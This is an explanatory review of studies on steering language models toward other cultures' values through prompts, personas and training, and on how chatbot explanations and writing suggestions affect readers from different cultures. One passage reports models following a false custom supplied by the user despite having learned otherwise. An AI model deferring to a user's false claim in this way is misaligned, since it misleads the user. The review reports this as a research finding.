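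Researchers have tried three ways of getting a model to answer as another population would. They have changed the language of the prompt, told the model to answer as a person from a named country or culture (cultural prompting), and trained the model further on local data, such as a country's survey answers. The first two only require changing the prompt, while the third requires data and computing power that few users have.

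### Early results with cultural prompting

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early test. It gave five GPT models the ten questions behind the map of values, asking them to answer first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4o, which was added in a later version of the paper, this cultural prompting reduced the average distance between the model and a country from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries, and for the other models the figure was as high as 81%. These models are now old, but later work has found one of the same patterns.

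| | GPT-4o's distance by default | As a person from there |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

By default, GPT-4o answered almost exactly as Finns do, but when prompted to answer as a Finn, it gave answers far from theirs. Its default similarity to Finns therefore can't have come from an accurate representation of what Finns think. This is another reason not to infer much from which country's answers are closest to a model's.

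### A Chinese persona for a Chinese model

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, combined the first two methods. They gave six models 24 questions, mostly about work and private life, from a survey designed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. The answers produce scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences:

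$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{6} |m_k - c_k|$$

Here *m* is the model's score on a dimension and *c* is the country's. Luther and Brown call a total of up to 90 strong alignment and a total of up to 120 soft alignment. Each cell below gives the distance from the United States, then the distance from China.

| | English, no country | Chinese, no country | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, Chinese persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
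| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 120 / 234 | 139 / 177 | 63 / 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 145 / 196 | 155 / 171 | 102 / 222 |
| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 99 / 213 | 268 / 164 | 182 / 149 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 137 / 186 | 130 / 115 | 137 / 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 183 / 89 | 179 / 161 | 176 / 93 |

Both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in every condition, while some conditions moved GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 closer to China. Luther and Brown group GPT-5 with the DeepSeek models because it never came within 120 points of China. But GPT-5 did respond to a Chinese persona, which made it closer to China than to the United States in both languages. In English it seems to have responded too strongly, since its individualism score fell from 85 to −6 on a scale meant to run from 0 to 100.

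DeepSeek-V3 gave the strangest result. In English, the Chinese persona cut its individualism score from 95.5 to 9.75, but in Chinese the same persona produced a score of 97.25, slightly more American than the English score with no country named. Part of this may be chance, because each condition had only 20 completed surveys and the researchers had set the models' answers to vary a great deal.

The distances also depend on which other models are in the study. Hofstede's method adds a constant to each dimension, and Luther and Brown chose constants that centred the scores of all their models and prompts on 50, so a different set of models would have changed every distance in the table. Such placements are unstable. GPT-4's default was closer to China than to the United States in this study, closest to Australia in the study by Tao and colleagues, and closest to Iran in *The American Ghost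 in the Machine*, also by Luther and Brown.

That study tried personas from six countries on eight models. Cultural prompting brought seven of the models closer to the six countries overall, but moved Llama 3.1 27% farther away. The French personas failed in all eight models, with answers on average 72 points closer to those of the United States than to those of France. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 153 points from France by default and 209 points away when answering as a French person. GPT-4o also moved farther away in the case of Finland.

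### Playing a part or making a forecast

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of indicating a country in a prompt, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic with Egypt and English with Kenya. One prompt changed only the language. The others added "I am from Egypt", told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how it thought someone from Egypt would answer.

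They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to the people of that country:

$$\text{gain} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

*B* is the model's default answer in English, *R* is its answer to the new prompt, *H* is the spread of human answers, and *d* is a distance from 0 to 1. A negative gain means the prompt made the match worse.

| | Language only | "I am from…" | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
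| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language alone barely helped, and it slightly worsened the match with human answers for three of the models. Even the best gains were modest. GPT-5.4 started 0.343 away from the human answers, and forecasting closed about a fifth of that gap. It could not have closed the whole gap, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. Gemini's figure also looks slightly better than it should, because the model gave no usable answer to 21% of the forecasting questions.

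The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on religion. They were small or negative for Britain, Canada and the United States, and on trust in institutions. The models' answers seem to reflect that Jordanians are more religious than Americans, but not how Canadians differ from the British.

Three models built for particular languages, Jais (Arabic), Airavata (Hindi) and YandexGPT (Russian), forecast their own region's answers less well than GPT-5.4 and Gemini did. Jais's forecasts were slightly worse than its default answers. But Jais and YandexGPT are small models, so these results are weak evidence of what a large Arabic model could do.

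For three of the four models, forecasting how Egyptians would answer worked better than answering as an Egyptian. These models apparently have information about Egyptians that they don't fully use when told to answer as one.

### Advice in Korean and advice from a "Korean speaker"

The results so far all come from survey answers. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, studied written advice, which is closer to explanation. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum. In one condition, the model received and answered the question in one of 12 other languages, and its answer was then translated into English. In the other, it received the question in English and answered in English as a "native speaker" of one of those languages.

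One user complained that her boyfriend always says "I didn't mean to" when he gets feedback. Working in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested asking him not to hear the feedback as an attack. When it wrote in English as a native Korean speaker would, it suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

The persona answers used more words of warmth and belonging than the answers written in the other languages, but their advice was less concrete and gave less help with planning what to say. The model that rated the advice also judged it less attentive to people's feelings. In a separate test, the models had to recommend confronting the other person, redirecting the problem (through a mediator or a compromise, say) or disengaging.

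| | Confront | Redirect | Disengage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

The persona changed confrontation by 1.8 points and the language changed it by 5.3. In the survey studies, personas generally had a larger effect than language. One possible reason for the difference is that "native Korean speaker" is less specific than "person from South Korea". Labels of this kind are especially unspecific for Arabic or Spanish, which people speak in many countries.

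Poor translation of the questions doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it persisted in all 12 languages when Won and Hu kept only the best translations. But the difference may come from using any language other than English, rather than from anything about Koreans or Swedes, because it appears in German, Dutch and Swedish as well as Korean and Arabic. No Koreans answered the questions, so we also don't know which version is closer to what a Korean would say. Whichever is closer, a researcher who uses a persona as an easier substitute for working in Korean is measuring something else.

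### Whom a persona blames

Blame is even closer to attribution. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) took 11,270 quarrels from the same Reddit forum as Yu and colleagues and rewrote each one with every combination of a man or a woman as the narrator and as the other person. Four models then decided whether the narrator was at fault. Changing a gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, but the changes mostly favoured women. Models were somewhat more lenient towards female narrators, and the odds that the narrator was blamed were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman.

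In one story, the male narrator refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts that the degree will pay for itself. The partner enrols and then drops out. All four models cleared the narrator when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. In Llama's explanations, dropping out was the boyfriend's own decision, but the narrator had put money before the girlfriend's "educational goals and aspirations".

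The researchers then repeated the test on 766 of the quarrels, using personas from 19 countries whose gender was male, female or unstated. For each of the three models they could analyse, the narrator got more blame for wronging a woman in all 57 combinations of country and persona gender. A 2018 study by Kuba Krys and others found that people's tendency to rate women more favourably is weaker in more gender-equal societies. The personas showed no clear pattern of this kind.

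So a persona that changes a model's survey answers may leave the way it assigns blame mostly unchanged. But the test used quarrels from a mostly Western forum, and a persona could make a model harsher or kinder to everyone without affecting the gap between men and women. The verdicts also don't show whether a model given a persona attributed behavior more to the person or to the situation.

### An outsider's stereotype

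The main objection to cultural prompting is that the model may produce an outsider's idea of a population. Wedgwood and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Esin Durmus and others in which prompts that named a country could lead a model to give stereotyped justifications. Suppose a model is told to explain a failed exam as a Korean would, and it mentions family duty every time. Its answers would pass a simple test because they shift in the direction that the experiments on people predict, even though Koreans also explain behaviour by character.

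The error can go either way. Caricature means exaggerating the differences between populations, and flattening means shrinking them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure both with one number. They work out how far each country's spread of answers is from the average of all the countries, first for people and then for a model's personas, and divide the second figure by the first:

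$$\text{CDP} = \frac{\text{divergence between personas' countries}}{\text{divergence between real countries}}$$

A result of 100% means the differences are as large as the real ones. The invented figures below show the share of people in two countries who blame a student for failing.

| | Country X | Country Y | Gap | CDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 100% |
| Caricature | 70% | 30% | 40 points | about 415% |
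| Flattening | 55% | 45% | 10 points | about 25% |

Doubling the gap roughly quadruples the score, so the percentages sound more dramatic than the gaps they describe.

Chae and colleagues used each of four open models to simulate 300 respondents per country, then asked them questions from the World Values Survey and a personality test. Personas that specified only a country scored between 184% and 501%, which is caricature. The figures in the table imply that these personas made differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as they should be. Personas with a detailed age, personality, set of beliefs and way of life scored between 14% and 59%, which is flattening.

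Some of what looks like caricature may be a lack of variety within each country's simulated answers. The measure ignores the order of the answer options, so if every simulated Kenyan chose 3 and every simulated Indian chose 4, it would count the two countries as completely different. It also ignores the direction of the difference, so a model that swapped Kenya's and India's answers could still score 100%. The flattening is also at least partly an effect of the study's design, because the researchers drew the detailed personas' traits without regard to country.

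Flattening is hard to notice because the detailed personas usually came closest to each country's real answers on standard measures. Real countries differ from one another much less than models differ from people. On the values questions, giving every country the same average answers would add an error only 9% as large as the models' typical error. A study that reports only how close each persona is to its country could therefore miss the loss of nearly every difference between countries.

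### Training on local answers

Further training also appears to flatten the differences between countries. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six fairly small models on the survey answers of 20 people in each of 14 countries. Training improved the models' match with other people from those countries by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The paper also measured how much the answers of personas from different countries differed, with 0 meaning that they always agree. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before this training, and all of them scored below 11 after it, with one version of Gemma 2 at 0.5.

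The trained models had learned to give popular answers. When asked how often they attended religious services, they mostly chose the most common human answer, although only 39% of people choose it. This is a sensible strategy for a model that must give one answer and is scored on how close it gets. But this kind of training would be a poor way to learn how Moroccans explain misfortune if it taught the model to give the most common explanation in the training data for everyone.

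Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, trained models on the typical answers of groups within Singapore, such as women of a certain age. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4% for combinations of traits that the models had not seen in training, such as Chinese Buddhists. Some of the improvement carried over to open-ended answers, in which the models gave reasons for opinions rather than for events. Training also widened the differences in how well the models imitated different groups when the researchers took the size of the errors into account.

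### Knowing where a user is from

Users often hint at where they live, though most never ask a chatbot to answer as someone from there would. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested whether models use such hints. They wrote conversations in which a user, for example, mentioned buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac or gave a phone number in the French format. The user then asked about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. A French user should get 40 °C and an American 104 °F.

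With one hint, the best models in each family identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two they were nearly always right. Their choice of units improved much more slowly, because they didn't apply what they knew about the country to the question unless told to. Instructing the models to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap, particularly in the larger ones, but the smaller models still fell short.

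Units of measurement are an easy case because each country has a correct answer. It is much less clear whether a chatbot should change its explanation of a failed exam because the user has a Korean phone number. The user may be an American teaching in Seoul, or a Korean who does not want an explanation based on family duty.

### What steering shows about the default

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence of how a model answers by default. They built 9,261 everyday situations from descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan full of mistakes, and the documented custom is to point them out indirectly. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B gave advice, and two other models judged whether it fitted the custom. The table shows the share of advice judged to fit.

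| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country named | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and true custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When no country was named, the advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the others. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. The researchers also measured how much naming a country changed a model's internal activity just before it answered. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, as one would expect if the United States was already more or less their default.

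The default is therefore one of several styles these models can produce, and it leans towards English-speaking countries, at least in advice about manners. It isn't American in every respect, since the models Miao and colleagues tested gave most measurements in metric units even though they often guessed that an unknown user was American. The other styles may not reflect how the people they are named after would answer. The customs in this study come from an Australian reference website, so a model could do well by repeating what outsiders say about Thailand.

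Multiple-choice tests also make steering look more effective than it is. When the models only had to choose between two options, naming the country led them to pick the documented custom 76% to 87% of the time, well above the figures for free-form advice. The survey studies, which make up most of the evidence on steering, may therefore overstate its effect. Only the studies of advice and blame come close to testing explanations, and none of them counted the causes that a model gives with and without a persona.

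The last row of the table shows that when the prompt included a false custom, the models usually followed it, even in many cases where they had chosen correctly from the country's name alone. Blocking the false statement inside Llama and Gemma returned their advice to about where it had been with only the country named, so they had retained what they had learned about the country. A user who tells a chatbot that Koreans always attribute failure to family duty will probably get a matching explanation, even if the model has learned otherwise.

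## Effects on readers from other cultures

Most people ask a chatbot why something happened without mentioning any cultural group, and read the default answer. If that answer explains events in a way that is foreign to them, they may find it unsatisfying, or they may gradually start to explain events that way themselves. The evidence on both possibilities is thin. Most of it concerns explanations of AI decisions, writing style and emotional support, and very little concerns questions such as why a student failed an exam.

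### Explanations of what a machine "thinks"

Explainable AI research builds tools that tell people why an AI system made a decision, such as refusing a loan. Peters and Carman argue that the field wrongly assumes that everyone shares a Western preference for explanations based on internal causes. Most tools for the general public report something inside the system, such as how much weight it gave to each factor, and many use mental terms like "thinks" and "knows". Researchers defend this style by arguing that people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires, so such explanations are short and easy to follow. Experiments have found that people outside the West often explain behaviour by roles and circumstances instead, so Peters and Carman conclude that many of them may want AI decisions explained that way too.

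If they are right, there could be practical problems. AIhub's *Understanding AI outputs* (2024), a shorter account of this research for general readers, warns that people who get an unsatisfactory explanation of an important decision will probably distrust the decision, even if it is an accurate medical diagnosis.

Peters and Carman rewrote some explanations from published studies to show what they mean. In one, a learning app called Wiski tells a pupil that it "thinks" an exercise matches her level. In their version, it tells her that the exercise matched most other users at her level. In another, a program called ShapeBot "knows" what something is because it "realizes" certain facts about it. In their version, it gives that answer because its task is to do so when presented with those facts.

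The Wiski example changes where the cause lies, but it also adds evidence from other users, and a pupil in Ohio might prefer it for that reason alone. The ShapeBot example is cleaner, but "it is my task" is true of everything the program does, so only the list of facts helps the reader understand this particular answer.

The categories are also broad. An explanation that lists a loan applicant's income and debts counts as internal because it reports what the system weighed, but the applicant may well read it as a description of her circumstances.

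A bigger problem is that the experiments asked how people explain other people. Americans and Chinese people explained levers almost identically, so if a reader in Seoul sees a loan program as more like a lever than a bank clerk, the attribution research gives little reason to expect her to want a different explanation than a reader in Chicago would. Peters and Carman cite a study in which participants from outside WEIRD countries emphasised how artificial a virtual agent was, while WEIRD participants emphasised how human it seemed. That is a good reason to avoid phrases like "Wiski thinks" outside the West, but it also suggests that people there may not explain machines the way they explain people.

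Some of the other differences that Peters and Carman list concern phrasing rather than causes. East Asian participants in several studies preferred indirect advice, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches", to a plain "Drink water." A chatbot's explanation could therefore sound rude or polite to a Japanese reader regardless of whether it gets the cause right.

### Whom the researchers asked

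Peters and Carman also reviewed 206 studies in which people judged explanations of AI decisions. All of them appeared between 2012 and July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In 193 of them (94%), the researchers showed no sign of having considered that culture might affect the results. Nearly half (99) did not report where their participants came from.

Of the 107 studies that reported participants' backgrounds, 87 had only participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, 11 had a mixture and 9 had only non-WEIRD participants. Participants came from the United States in 53 studies and from India in 4. Yet 75 of the 107 drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general, such as "users prefer X". Studies with broader conclusions did not have more diverse samples.

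Researchers who tested only non-WEIRD participants made such broad claims nearly as often, in five of nine studies compared with 63 of the 87 WEIRD ones. Overgeneralising therefore seems common in the field, and its effect is lopsided because so many of the samples are Western. Some of the findings may hold everywhere, but these papers rarely gave a reason to think so. The review covered only papers in English, so it could have missed Chinese research with Chinese participants.

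None of the 206 studies compared people's reactions to internal and external explanations in the way Peters and Carman propose, which is the most important gap for the argument about inner states. Only seven considered explanations that cite things like social rules or functions. The claim that readers in collectivist cultures would prefer the rewritten ShapeBot was a prediction, as Peters and Carman say.

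### Later tests of what people prefer

Later studies come closer to testing the prediction. *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) measured whether people thought analytically or holistically and which explanations they preferred from an AI agent in four scenarios. Holistic thinkers tended to prefer explanations that cited the agent's goal, and analytic thinkers preferred ones that cited its belief. Preferences also varied with gender, religion, education and party affiliation.

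Whether this result bears on the prediction depends on how goals and beliefs are classified. Both are inner states, but an example from a follow-up study shows that they can be hard to distinguish from roles and circumstances. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) described a household robot that had prepared a meal. The "belief" explanation was that it was close to a usual mealtime, which most readers would call a circumstance. The robot's ultimate goal was to meet its user's needs, which sounds much like a duty. The holistic thinkers' preference for goals could therefore support Peters and Carman, if a goal is like a role, or count against them, if a belief is really a fact about the situation. Kopecka and colleagues found the theory ambiguous enough that they declined to predict a direction.

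The paper's 468 participants found explanations most useful when these gave both the goal and the belief. The paper belongs to a larger cross-cultural project, but all its participants were from the United Kingdom, so it shows that people within one country differ in what they find useful but doesn't show that countries do.

Two experiments compared countries directly. In one, *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu had 297 people in Germany and South Korea judge a chatbot built on GPT-4, and varied how much contextual information it gave. Koreans trusted the chatbot more and had a better experience with it. Country, topic and the amount of context also interacted to shape people's impressions. This is some evidence that people in two countries can react differently to the same explanation, but the general difference in trust may have little to do with explanation,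 since someone who sees AI as an opportunity will probably like most of what a chatbot writes.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested human-like design on 2,400 people, 400 in each of the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. People everywhere may be ready to see a mind in a chatbot that behaves like a person, but as the title indicates, the effects on trust and engagement varied by country. The phrase "Wiski thinks" is a small human-like feature, so it could help in one country and do nothing in another. Detecting such effects requires large samples. Even with about 100 people per condition in each country, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations within a country. Said and colleagues had fewer participants in total than this study had in each country.

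Factors other than culture may also affect which explanations readers value. Ahn et al. (2025) study how much people value different explanations of AI-based decisions, such as the denial of a loan. They treat an explanation's value as depending on the person, the context and the explanation together, and point to individual traits such as decision-making style. If two readers in Lagos differ more from each other than the average reader in Lagos differs from the average reader in Leeds, a company would do better to ask readers what they want than to rely on their country.

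A direct test would not be difficult. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 839 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China, in their own languages, to choose between pairs of AI systems with different traits in medical, financial and educational settings. Researchers could use the same design with pairs of explanations that give the same facts and differ only in whether they cite the system's "thinking" or its task. The Worldwide Universities Network (2026) describes a planned experiment with a version of ChatGPT that shows how confident it is and why it gave an answer. The partners are in New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the Netherlands, of which only Indonesia is outside the West.

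### Indians and Americans writing with GPT-4o

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied how using a model affects people, rather than what people prefer. Their participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI. The others got suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, and could accept them with one key.

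The researchers didn't tell GPT-4o to be American, and doing so in a preliminary check made little difference. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and Christmas for a festival. When Indians wrote about a public figure, the first name it suggested was never the one they chose.

The paper's summary reports that the suggestions gave Americans larger gains in efficiency than Indians. This needs some unpacking.

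| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

Indians saved slightly more time, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The advantage for Americans appears only when the researchers divide writing speed by the number of suggestions a person accepted:

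$$\text{gain per suggestion} = \frac{\text{words} / \text{seconds}}{\text{suggestions accepted}}$$

If two people each write 60 words in 180 seconds, but one accepts three suggestions and the other six, the second person's score is half the first's, even though they wrote equally fast. The formula also doesn't subtract people's writing speed without suggestions, which was lower for Indians. Agarwal and colleagues compared only texts with at most seven accepted suggestions, which reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it.

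They also report that Indians had to modify suggestions more often, in 63.5% of texts against 59.4%. But their resampling gives each figure a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. The fairest summary is that the suggestions saved both groups similar amounts of time and that Indians let GPT-4o write more of their text.

The evidence on style is better. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. Average similarity between Indians' and Americans' texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. When only the Indians had suggestions, their texts moved closer to what Americans wrote unaided (by 0.22 standard deviations). When only the Americans had suggestions, their texts moved about half as much towards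 what Indians wrote unaided (0.12).

The significance tests for these results treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent observations, though they come from only 118 people. The rise in similarity is probably real, but the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 is less certain than it looks.

A simpler test gave the same result. The researchers trained a classifier to guess whether an Indian or an American had written a text. It was right 91% of the time for unaided texts and 84% for texts written with suggestions, so its error rate nearly doubled. Better grammar doesn't explain this, because the suggestions reduced grammatical errors about equally in both groups.

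The examples are perhaps more persuasive than the statistics. One Indian participant who described Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, along with earthen lamps and cows. Another, with suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", a description that would also fit Christmas. A participant who wrote about biryani without suggestions explained how people make it in Malabar and what to eat with it, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors". The two groups differed little in what they chose to write about. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none did without, while 44% with suggestions and 54% without wrote about an Indian public figure. Only 36 people had suggestions and 24 did not, so neither difference means much.

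### Whether the reasons changed as well

The email comes close to an explanation, because the instructions asked people to say why they needed to be away. It was also where the two groups became hardest to tell apart. The classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, while always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time. However, the study did not count causes, and the texts about biryani were not explanations.

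It is unclear whether the reasons given for leave also changed. An Indian employee might ask for two weeks off for a cousin's wedding or a parent's operation, and an American might write that he needs to recharge. GPT-4o's most common suggestions for this task were phrases such as "finds you well", so the similarity between the emails could come entirely from politeness formulas. There were also only 118 emails in all, so the classifier had few to learn from. Someone could settle the question by reading the emails and noting the reason in each, which would take much less work than the original experiment.

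### Advice that assumes a different family

People who ask a chatbot for emotional support often want an explanation of what they are going through, and a poor cultural fit matters more in that explanation than in one about food. For *The Typing Cure* (2024), Inhwa Song and others interviewed 21 people from different cultural backgrounds who had used chatbots for mental health support. Some had received advice that did not fit their families or their language.

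For example, a woman who lives with her husband's parents might write that she is exhausted, and the chatbot might tell her to set boundaries and make time for herself. This advice treats her family as an outside pressure on her and implies that the pressure explains her exhaustion. She may think instead that she is exhausted because her sister-in-law has stopped doing her part. Interviews with 21 people can show that a problem exists and what it feels like, but not how common it is or whether American users get advice that fits any better.

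### "I'm an immigrant"

Making chatbots pay more attention to who the user is can go wrong, as an audit by Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) shows. *CompAIssionate Other* took 1,307 social media posts by people in distress, most of them expressing suicidal thoughts or describing self-harm, and added one sentence to the beginning, such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White". The rest of each post stayed the same and never mentioned the writer's identity. Six models, including Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, then replied to every version.

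Opening a post with a sentence about the writer's identity made little difference to whether the models recognised the danger or pointed the writer to a crisis service, but it changed the explanation in some replies. One writer was worried about rent, a relationship and the aftermath of surgery. When the post began with "I'm White", the reply mentioned financial worries. When it began with "I'm an immigrant", the reply mentioned "your immigration status" instead. Another writer felt alone after a friend's death and said nobody had noticed. When that writer identified as Black, the reply attributed the loneliness to an expectation that Black people be the strong or happy ones in a group.

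Another model judged whether each reply treated the writer's identity as a cause of the distress. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 49. The table shows the two models that most often treated identity as a cause. The marginalised identities include immigrant, Black, Muslim, disabled and gay, and the majority identities are White, Christian, straight and cisgender.

| | Marginalised identities | Majority identities | Immigrants only |
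|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, suicidal posts from Reddit | 4.6% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, posts about self-harm | 8.7% | 0.3% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, suicidal posts from Reddit | 4.8% | 0.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, posts about self-harm | 8.9% | 0.2% | 20% |

Averaged over the six models, the error occurred in only 2% to 4% of replies to marginalised writers of these posts, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, almost never made it. It was somewhat more common (6%) in a separate set of posts about loneliness with no suicidal content. Immigrants got such explanations most often, but fewer than 3% of the replies to them mentioned a service for immigrants, while replies to gay or trans writers quite often included a specialised helpline.

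A human listener might also take an unprompted mention of being an immigrant as a hint, since people don't usually announce this for no reason. But "I'm a student" was just as unprompted, and the models treated it as a cause in at most 1.4% of replies. The explanation may also sometimes be correct, since discrimination does cause distress. Goel and colleagues accept this, but object to inferring the cause of one person's trouble from a pattern in a population.

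They call the pattern "compassionate othering", a term from research on medical students who described refugee patients with sympathy but saw them mainly as refugees. A chatbot makes this mistake when it invents a person's circumstances from a label, for example by blaming an immigrant's sadness on immigration. Peters and Carman worry about the opposite mistake, where a chatbot ignores a student's circumstances and blames every failed exam on laziness.

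This also complicates any count of causes. Stress over immigration status lies outside the person, so a coder would class the reply as situational, and the model would seem more sensitive to context than it is. The model put the writer in a category and explained the distress by what usually happens to members of that category, which is closer to how Aristotle explained the stone. It did not consider the writer's actual circumstances, which were rent and surgery.

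### Are people starting to reason alike?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) fear a much larger effect. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, they argue that models reflect dominant styles of language and reasoning, and that people will become more alike as more of them rely on the same few models. If so, even people who have never used a model would eventually be affected by whose explanations it has learned.

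Researchers have measured part of this claim and predict the rest. Agarwal and colleagues measured a change in what people write while a model is making suggestions. They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with a model whose suggestions favoured one view also shifted their own views towards it. Neither experiment shows that people's habits of explanation changed, or that any change lasted after they stopped using the model.

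There is some reason to take the prediction seriously. If Morris and colleagues are right that people pick up theories of behaviour mainly from texts, a person who reads ten chatbot explanations a day is learning a lot from one source. But nobody supposes that the pictures shown to the bicultural students changed their attributions permanently. People can probably write in a chatbot's style at work and still explain their relatives' behaviour as they always have.

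The writing experiment also suggests that "Westernisation" is only part of the effect. Suggestions made Americans' texts more similar to one another by about as much as they did Indians' texts. Both groups seem to have moved towards GPT-4o's style, which Americans' writing was already closer to. If models are outliers from every human population, as several of the values studies found, people who imitate them would become unlike the people of any country today. Their explanations of a stranger's failure might be kinder than the average person's, since many models are reluctant to blame people. But it would be a loss if nobody thought of a duty to a grandmother as a reason any more.

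A good test would measure how people in several countries explain events before they start using a chatbot regularly, and again some months later without the chatbot's help. It would also need a comparison group that doesn't use chatbots, which is getting harder to arrange.

### What a chatbot should do

The proposals are to match explanations to the reader's culture, hold to one standard for everyone, or offer more than one explanation. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) argues for models that can adapt to the reader's culture, but concludes that today's models can imitate some cultural differences without being able to reason as a local would. A model that tries may produce a stereotyped persona instead.

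Miao and colleagues found that models often have information about where a user is from but fail to use it. They chose units of measurement for their test because they considered these relatively safe to personalise, and they note that people still disagree about what else a model should adapt. A match based on nationality will often be wrong because most of the variation in values lies within countries, and the University of the Philippines found no clear East–West divide in thinking to match. Peters and Carman, who also see this danger, suggest that instead of dividing users into individualists and collectivists, researchers record nationality, ethnicity, country of residence and home language separately and see which, if any, predicts what people want.

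Matching output to a user's culture is also difficult in the kind of writing tool the Indian participants used. A chatbot user can say that she is Indian and ask for an answer that takes this into account, but someone who gets suggestions inside an email program can't. GPT-4o did switch to Indian suggestions, but only once the writer had supplied an Indian context in the text.

The argument for a single standard is partly about values. Zhou and colleagues compared five models' survey answers with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and with regional charters from Asia, the Middle East and Africa. The less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights, especially on gender. For instance, some models agreed that a husband should always know where his wife is.

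This trade-off is real but modest. The five models differ in many ways besides how Western they are. BLOOM dates from 2022 and probably had less of the training that teaches models to avoid such answers, so its lapses may come from that rather than from its wider range of cultures. The answers also concern values rather than explanations. Still, explanations can have the same problem. In a place where many people would explain a husband's violence by his wife's disobedience, a chatbot that matched local habits would repeat that explanation, and few people who call for cultural diversity in AI want that.

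The other argument for a single standard is that explanations should be true. A value may suit one place and not another, but if a bank's system refused a loan because of missed payments, that is the reason in every country, and an explanation that gave a more agreeable reason would be false. A single standard also did well in the audit of distressed users. When the researchers replaced the general instruction to be helpful and empathetic with a protocol developed with a clinician, the models blamed the writer's identity in fewer than 1% of replies and pointed to a crisis service in at least 93%. But the models also became less likely to mention identity at all, which would be a drawback for a writer whose trouble came from discrimination.

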